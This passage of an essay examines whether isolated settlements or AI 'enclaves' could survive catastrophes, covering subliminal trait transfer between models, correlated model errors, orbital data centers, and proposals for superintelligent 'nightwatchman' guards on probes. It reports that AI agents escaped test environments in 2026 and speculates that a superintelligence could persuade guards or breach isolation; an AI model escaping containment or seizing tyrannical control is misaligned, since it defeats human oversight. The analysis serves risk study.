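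Nief and colleagues consider the effect fragile. It appeared in their experiments when they trained a small add-on to the student, but disappeared when they retrained all of the student's weights or changed its standing instructions. Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the effect was usually absent after full retraining and strong when they limited how far the student could change. Tang and colleagues saw it after full retraining, though in a very small model.

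A trait that gets through can last. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) trained ten generations of models. They gave the first a preference for owls and trained each later one on numbers generated by the one before. The first model mentioned owls in every test answer, the second in 55.6 percent and the tenth in 21.1 percent. With the usual standing instructions removed, the tenth never mentioned owls, but measurements of its internal activity still showed traces of the preference, so a settlement that tested only its models' answers could miss an inherited trait. The researchers chose two of their three chains because the teacher models produced plenty of usable data, so the rates may not be typical.

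### The same wrong answers

Models can also fail together with no transfer between them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared pairs of models on questions that both had answered wrongly, and found that they often chose the same wrong answer. Models agreed more often when they shared features and when they were more accurate. One model from Google and one from the company Writer agreed on more than 99.8 percent of the questions they both got wrong, although neither company has announced any connection between the models.

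Several enclaves might consult one another before a risky decision, but this safeguard is weaker if their AI models make the same mistakes. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a test of legal knowledge, models that missed a question picked the same wrong answer 87 percent of the time. If fifteen models were each right 80 percent of the time and erred independently, their majority would be right on 99.6 percent of questions. The actual vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3 percent, less than the best single model's 90.5 percent, even though at least one model answered correctly on 98.4 percent.

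Some of this agreement comes from the exam questions themselves. A wrong option can look right to anyone, including a human expert, and when the official answer is mistaken, models that agree on a different one may be right. Exam questions also differ greatly from decisions about dangerous technology. But if the best models make the most similar mistakes, enclaves that each choose the best model on the market will tend to have the same blind spots.

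### Data centers in orbit

An enclave in orbit might seem well isolated, because nobody can carry an infected drive into it. According to Forethought's *Will We Really Put Data Centers in Space?*, Google announced a plan in November 2025 for satellites carrying its AI chips, and SpaceX asked the US communications regulator in early 2026 for permission to operate up to a million data-center satellites. Scientific American reported that SpaceX wants to place them 500 to 2,000 kilometers up.

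Ars Technica's *How hard is it to build orbital data centers, actually?* (2026) puts the planned total at 120 gigawatts. That matches Techstrong IT's figure of roughly 120 kilowatts of computing per satellite for the first design. The hardware is at an early stage. SpaceX intends to launch its first AI satellite in the last quarter of 2027 and many more in 2028, according to Channel Insider's *SpaceXAI and Nvidia Take AI Into Orbit* (2026).

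A signal takes between 2 and 7 milliseconds to climb 500 to 2,000 kilometers, so the delay between the satellites and a data center on the ground would be about the same as between two data centers in the same region. The satellites would also be in constant contact with the ground, because they would be answering questions for paying customers on Earth. Sacra's investment research report *Starlink as Orbital Compute Backbone* forecasts that SpaceX's existing network of laser links and ground stations will carry the traffic.

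Putting computers in orbit would remove only one of the four connections an enclave has to cut, the one through people and devices. The satellites would keep their network links and use chips from Nvidia, which also supplies data centers on Earth. They would probably run the same models as their owner's computers on the ground. The Slammer worm could have reached such a satellite if the satellite had run the vulnerable software, and a faulty update could reach it too.

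Orbit also makes recovery harder. Many of the machines that crashed in 2024 needed someone to repair them by hand, and nobody could do that for a million satellites. Their owner could turn some of them into an enclave by switching off their links, but those satellites would then earn nothing and would still need replacements from Earth as they wore out.

### What carries over to more capable systems

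In 2026 AI developers disclosed that agents had left the test environments meant to contain them. No one has yet had to contain a system far more capable than people, so all the evidence comes from weaker ones, and failures of isolation are more informative than successes. If a 376-byte program can get in through a forgotten data line, a superintelligence can too. Stuxnet may have taken months to reach Natanz, but that doesn't show that an enclave could hold out as long against a system that plans better than its guards. Such a system might persuade the guards to let it in, or physically attack the building instead of its computers, as it might attack a distant world.

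Better AI would also help defenders. Slammer succeeded partly because no person could react within ten minutes, and Moore and colleagues called for automatic defences. A capable AI security system might detect an intrusion and cut the link within a second. But if every enclave bought its system from the same company, one faulty update could disrupt them all at once, as CrowdStrike's update did to its customers.

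None of these cases gives a figure for the spill-over probability q. People investigate and publish failures but rarely notice a disconnected computer that stays safe for twenty years, so nobody knows what share of isolated systems outsiders have reached. A disaster can also spread easily without destroying everything it reaches. Restarting a machine removed Slammer from its memory, the computers that crashed in 2024 worked again after repair, and most of the centrifuges at Natanz survived.

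The AI experiments are narrower still. A preference for owls is simple and harmless, and may spread more or less easily than a complicated goal. Vaid's agents copied a trick that helped them finish a task, and none was trying to spread it. An AI trying to influence other enclaves could choose what to send and learn from each attempt.

A better test would vary the degree of isolation, as the experiments with microbes did. Vaid rearranged the links between agents, but every agent always had six neighbors. Researchers could run groups of agents with no contact, occasional contact and constant contact, and compare how far cheating or an implanted trait spreads. If slight contact matters as much among AI agents as it did among bacteria and their viruses, an enclave that had only rare contact with outsiders would get little of the benefit of complete isolation.

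## Proposals for rules that keep one settlement from endangering the rest

Moving settlements farther apart can't protect them from a hazard that crosses any distance, so their safety depends on nobody releasing it. Writers who accept this have proposed weakening most settlements, delaying the settlers' departure or sending a guard with them.

### Settlements too weak to destroy the others

Ord had long thought that humanity should bind all its settlements to a common constitution that would forbid them to attack one another, build advanced weapons for that purpose or seize new territory improperly. But in the 2025 comment that contains his model, he recognized that a constitution wouldn't prevent accidents, since even one of 100 billion peaceful settlements could set off vacuum decay by mistake.

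He therefore suggested making almost all settlements incapable of causing a global catastrophe. Some would have no people, only robots gathering energy for a later project. In others, people would live well with simple technology, or inside virtual worlds where they couldn't affect anything outside. He also suggested finding all the hazards in advance and building several layers of safeguards against them.

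This would make the safety target far less extreme than the one in ten trillion per system Ord calculated for a full galaxy. If only a hundred settlements could cause a global catastrophe, it would be enough for each to have a one in 10,000 chance of causing one per century.

Harmless settlements would still need something to keep them running. Machines that harvest a star's energy or maintain a virtual world for millions of years would be powerful and probably intelligent, so they could become the danger themselves. People with simple technology could live without such machines on a world with breathable air, but they couldn't resettle other worlds after a disaster, so someone more capable would also have to survive.

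### Waiting before leaving

Stone asked in 2025 what a government would need in order to keep a whole galaxy safe, and listed six requirements. It would have to:

- spread ahead of the settlers or along with them
- be impossible to overthrow, manipulate or avoid
- know every possible route to a galactic catastrophe or to suffering on an astronomical scale
- be able to observe any activity that might lead there
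- have the power to stop anyone
- detect emerging alien civilizations and join or work with them.

Stone remarked that such knowledge and power "basically describe God" and admitted that the system had "very authoritarian vibes". Stone also considered a back door that would permit a galactic catastrophe if the government failed to prevent astronomical suffering. This seems to contradict the requirement that nobody can manipulate the system, since anyone who could fake evidence of such suffering might be able to use the back door.

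No common government exists yet, so Stone proposed banning interstellar travel until one does. The plan could still work if a ship left early. A ship travelling at 1 percent of the speed of light would take 420 years to reach the nearest star, so one travelling at half the speed of light could leave 411 years later and still arrive first. The later ship would carry an invitation for the settlers to join the common government, though Stone conceded that settlers who refused might be able to defend themselves.

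A fast mission would be much harder to catch. If self-copying probes left at half the speed of light and pursuers followed a century later at nine-tenths, the pursuers would catch up about 112 light-years out. By then the probes could have reached more than 20,000 stars.

The ban would therefore have to stop almost every launch of that kind. If twenty organizations could launch self-copying probes, and each had a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of breaking the ban, the ban would have only a 14 percent chance of lasting a century. 80,000 Hours' *Space governance* warns that serious delays sometimes require more agreement between countries than is feasible, because companies want profits and governments worry about their rivals. It considers early agreement on property and weapons in space more promising.

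Supporters of a delay often connect it with the "long reflection", a proposed period in which a safe civilization would work out its values before doing anything irreversible. *Liberalism Forever* (2026) objects that this idea sounds liberal in the abstract but risks becoming illiberal in practice, and favors adapting existing liberal institutions instead. Hanson makes a related objection in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, a review of a book by the philosopher William MacAskill. He guesses that a central power able to restrain competition would make values converge much faster than competition would. If he is right, a pause that created such a power could reduce the options it was meant to preserve.

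### Control from a distance

Shared institutions have a better chance of working within the solar system. Crawford argued against Deudney that suitable institutions could reduce the risks of interplanetary war and totalitarian rule. *Cooperative Sovereignty on Mars* (2026) looks for lessons in the International Telecommunication Union and the Universal Postal Union. Countries have a reason to follow those unions' rules because they want their own signals and mail to get through. A settlement that gives up a dangerous experiment gets no immediate reward, so it would need a stronger reason to comply.

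The Outer Space Treaty limits the territorial expansion of states and requires them to oversee private organizations. *Constraints on Interstellar Sovereignty* (Haqq-Misra, 2023) considers which legal precedents would probably apply to missions to other stars, and the physical limits on governing there. Communication delay is a severe limit. *A nightwatchman on every probe*, an August 2026 essay from Forethought, credits Kevin Kohler with observing that past empires held together with delays of up to about three months, the time a ship took to sail from England to Australia. A message to the nearest star takes about 17 times as long. *Far coordination* concludes that policing might work between planets but not between stars, unless somebody finds a way to coordinate over such distances.

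In *The Coming Cosmic Control Conflict*, Hanson predicts that this problem will cause a major political conflict. He argues that human organizations have kept growing in size and scope, so a strong world government is likely within a few centuries. It would manage economic competition, population growth and changes in values. Independent colonies could undo that control by dropping the rules, growing without restraint and outcompeting industries at home. They would also lower the status of whoever ran the central government.

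The government would therefore want to control the colonies tightly or stop people from founding them. Control would be very hard, because colonists could not wait years for approval of each decision, and including them in government as equals would slow it drastically. A single group that escaped control and kept expanding could undo every success elsewhere, and escapes become more likely as colonies multiply and spread. Hanson concludes that the government would be strongly tempted to ban colonization beyond some manageable distance.

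His argument about distance is much stronger than his forecast of a world government, which assumes a historical trend will continue for centuries. But if both are right, Stone's temporary ban could easily become permanent, because the authority enforcing it would have its own reasons to keep it in place.

One of Hanson's readers imagined placing a governor and a garrison in each colony, and asked why they would obey a distant authority that would need generations to replace them. Several later proposals would make the governor an AI, which might follow its instructions far longer than a human dynasty.

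### Stone's three options

Stone returned to the problem in 2026 and argued that a galactic catastrophe becomes inevitable only if the actors in space are powerful, divergent and abundant. Divergent actors choose independently and may develop different values. Changing any one of these conditions would reduce the danger.

| Make actors | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Less powerful | Cap the resources that each may own, below the amount needed for a galactic catastrophe | Several could pool their resources, and some hazards may need few |
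| Less divergent | Send the same AI systems to every star and update them from one center | One flaw could affect every star |
| Less numerous | Stay near home, send only machines to gather resources, or expand in virtual worlds | Humanity gives up most independent settlements |

The cap assumes that total resources are the limiting factor. Stone thought vacuum decay might require at least a star's worth of energy. Strumia's electron streams needed little total energy but extremely powerful accelerators. Limiting giant accelerators might therefore be safer than limiting total resources, but neither would stop a small self-replicating machine.

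A cap also needs someone to enforce it. Stone considered a single enforcer with more resources than anyone else, which would oversee collaboration and draw borders, but worried that it could become corrupt or cause a catastrophe itself. Alternatively, neighbours could act together against anyone who exceeded the limit, but that would probably fail with billions of civilizations, because a few that disliked the rule could combine. Stone seemed more hopeful about Jacob Watts's idea of a network of monitors with little power of its own, which would delete irrelevant information and alert others to real dangers.

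Stone thought divergence was probably the easiest condition to change. It might disappear without any rules if advanced civilizations converge on similar values, or at least agree not to risk destroying everything, but nobody has evidence that they would. Stone declined to choose a favorite plan, to avoid helping to lock in a particular long-term goal. Stone also predicted that any plan made now will be very bad, and that a superintelligence will replace it if people learn to align AI. Stone put the probability that such hazards are real and could destroy a galactic civilization at 20 to 70 percent, "depending on the day".

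### A guard on every ship

Buck, a commenter on Stone's first essay, thought people would probably solve the problem by sending AI monitors with settlers to stop them from breaking certain laws. Forethought's essay develops this idea in the most detail. Its term "nightwatchman" comes from the philosopher Robert Nozick, who used it for a state that only protects people and property and enforces contracts.

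Under Forethought's proposal, every probe leaving the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. It would keep overwhelming power in the new colony, watch heavy industry and make sure no new superintelligence could interfere with it. It would also stop any further probe from leaving without a copy of the nightwatchman, so nightwatchmen would spread as fast as the settlers. Its code would protect property rights and forbid destroying the universe or creating astronomical suffering. Settlers would decide everything else.

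Safeguards against vacuum decay must operate within each settlement, because nobody can punish a settlement after it has triggered the decay. Neighbours might also be unable to intervene beforehand. Stone predicted in 2025 that attackers would have the advantage in interstellar conflict, but by 2026 thought basic physics favoured defenders. If the later view is right, outsiders would struggle to force a settlement to obey the rules.

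Forethought's essay says that guards sent later might fail to catch or overpower a rogue colony. Very slow probes without self-replicating technology could safely leave without guards, but Forethought acknowledges that nobody knows how capable a probe must be to be dangerous.

The guards would have to be extraordinarily reliable. Forethought wants the expected number of failures, across all civilizations and the whole future, to be far below one. If guards watched 100 billion star systems for a billion years, each could have only about a 1 in 10^20 chance of failing per century to keep the expected number of failures at 0.01. Testing could not confirm such a low rate. Forethought hopes that backups, error correction and mathematically verified software will make this reliability possible, but a proof that software follows its rules doesn't show that the rules cover every dangerous act.

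### If the guard fails or takes over

Identical guards would share their faults, so Forethought suggests designing them differently. It recognizes, though, that using more designs makes it more likely that at least one is flawed. Suppose each design has a 1 percent chance of a hidden flaw that would let a global catastrophe through. The chance of disaster is 1 percent if every guard has the same design, but 63 percent if there are a hundred independent designs, each guarding different stars. Variety would help if a failed guard could ruin only its own star system, but it makes things worse when one failure is enough to destroy everyone.

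A better arrangement might put three guards of different designs on every ship and act on the majority's decision, though this works only if no guard can overpower the other two. If every ship carried the same three designs and their flaws were independent, the chance that at least two were flawed would be about 0.03 percent. But today's AI models often make the same mistakes, as in the test of Colombian law, so the actual chance might be much higher.

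A guard with absolute power over a colony could also become its tyrant. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* explains how an institution run by AI might keep the same goals for millions of years. The institution could regularly reset its AI systems to a tested state, consult fresh copies of the originals about difficult decisions and settle disagreements by majority vote. It could also prevent anyone from building a rival or leaving its territory. These methods would preserve oppressive rules just as well as good ones. The paper describes what may be feasible if people first learn to give AI systems the goals they intend.

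Aviel Parrack, another commenter on Stone's essay, had long opposed strong space government for fear of tyranny. He was still very unsure but had begun to consider it, partly because nobody could rescue the victims of a cruel settlement if defenders have the advantage. He suggested giving enforcement power to AI systems with tightly restricted roles, and letting later generations amend the definitions of catastrophe and tyranny. Forethought supports the guards, but would probably oppose them without strong guarantees that they would enforce only the narrow code.

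Expiry dates might limit the damage. *What projects today could most improve a post-AGI world?* recommends that major new institutions lapse unless members renew them. It cites Intelsat, the international satellite organization, which began under interim agreements and got permanent ones nine years later. Forethought suggests that the guards could switch themselves off once the expansion of space has cut galaxies off from one another. That would take on the order of 100 billion years, and settlements in the same galaxy could still be harmed by one another's mistakes.

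Sending settlers without guards would also be hard to reverse. *AGI and Lock-in* counts independent waves of colonists as a possible form of lock-in because they could make a common government permanently impossible.

### Supervision and the freedom to fail

These rules also affect selection for prudence, which requires that settlements differ in caution and be able to destroy themselves. If every star had identical AI systems, settlements would differ too little in caution for selection to have much effect. Guards that prevented every disaster would keep reckless settlements alive, and those settlements would be just as reckless if the guards later failed.

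Supervision limited to global catastrophes would interfere with selection much less, since selection never worked against those. It could also give selection time to work. In the earlier example with a hundred settlements and q at 1 percent, there was only a 47 percent chance that no catastrophe became global before the reckless share fell to 10 percent. If guards stopped 99 of every 100 catastrophes that would have spread, the chance would rise to 99 percent.

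Some of the rules could also help cautious settlements compete. For example, limits on racing for territory would reduce the advantage reckless settlements gain by expanding faster.

But selection would continue only if a guard with complete power over a settlement let it destroy itself, even if that killed billions of people who had no say in the reckless decision. Parrack wrote that the collapse of even one star system seems unbearable. Forethought's code forbids astronomical suffering, which could oblige a guard to intervene in some local disasters. Anyone humane enough to want guards would probably want them to save the people in a settlement that was destroying itself, and selection would then largely stop. The guard would also have to survive the local catastrophe, or nobody would be watching the dangerous machines left in the ruins.

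### Drawing the line in advance

Policing only acts that could harm everyone is a compromise, but it requires a workable list of those acts. Some would be easy to spot. Accelerating a one-tonne probe to half the speed of light takes at least 1.4 × 10^19 joules, about eight days of humanity's present energy use, and a giant particle accelerator would be equally conspicuous. A dangerous AI would be harder to spot, since it might be only a file on a few drives until somebody ran it. Stone also worries about ideas so harmful that merely spreading them could bring down a civilization, and guarding against those would require policing speech.

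Many dangerous technologies are also useful. Machines that copy themselves could make a settlement self-sufficient, and a superintelligence could defend it. A total ban would leave settlements weaker, while a partial ban would require the guard to judge designs and intentions. If the guard reviewed a million projects, only one of them dangerous, and wrongly stopped one in every thousand harmless projects, it would block about 1,000 harmless projects to stop the dangerous one. A narrowly written code could therefore restrict much ordinary research.

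The list would also have to include hazards that nobody has discovered yet, which Stone assumed were at least half of them. Forethought expects scientists to identify nearly all hazards before humanity leaves the solar system. If they don't, authorities would have to send the guards updates, which would take a century to reach a star 100 light-years away. Anyone who seized control of the updates could also change the guards' rules everywhere.

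A reader of *A nightwatchman on every probe* proposed learning from experience what the rules should forbid. Society would increase everyone's resources tenfold, see what went wrong and then do it again, rather than give each person a vast share of the universe at once. About seven more steps would bring people to their full share of the Sun's energy while they still lived close enough together to correct mistakes. That seems more practical than writing a complete set of rules in advance, but a mistake with a superintelligence or a self-replicating machine could destroy everyone before they could learn from it.
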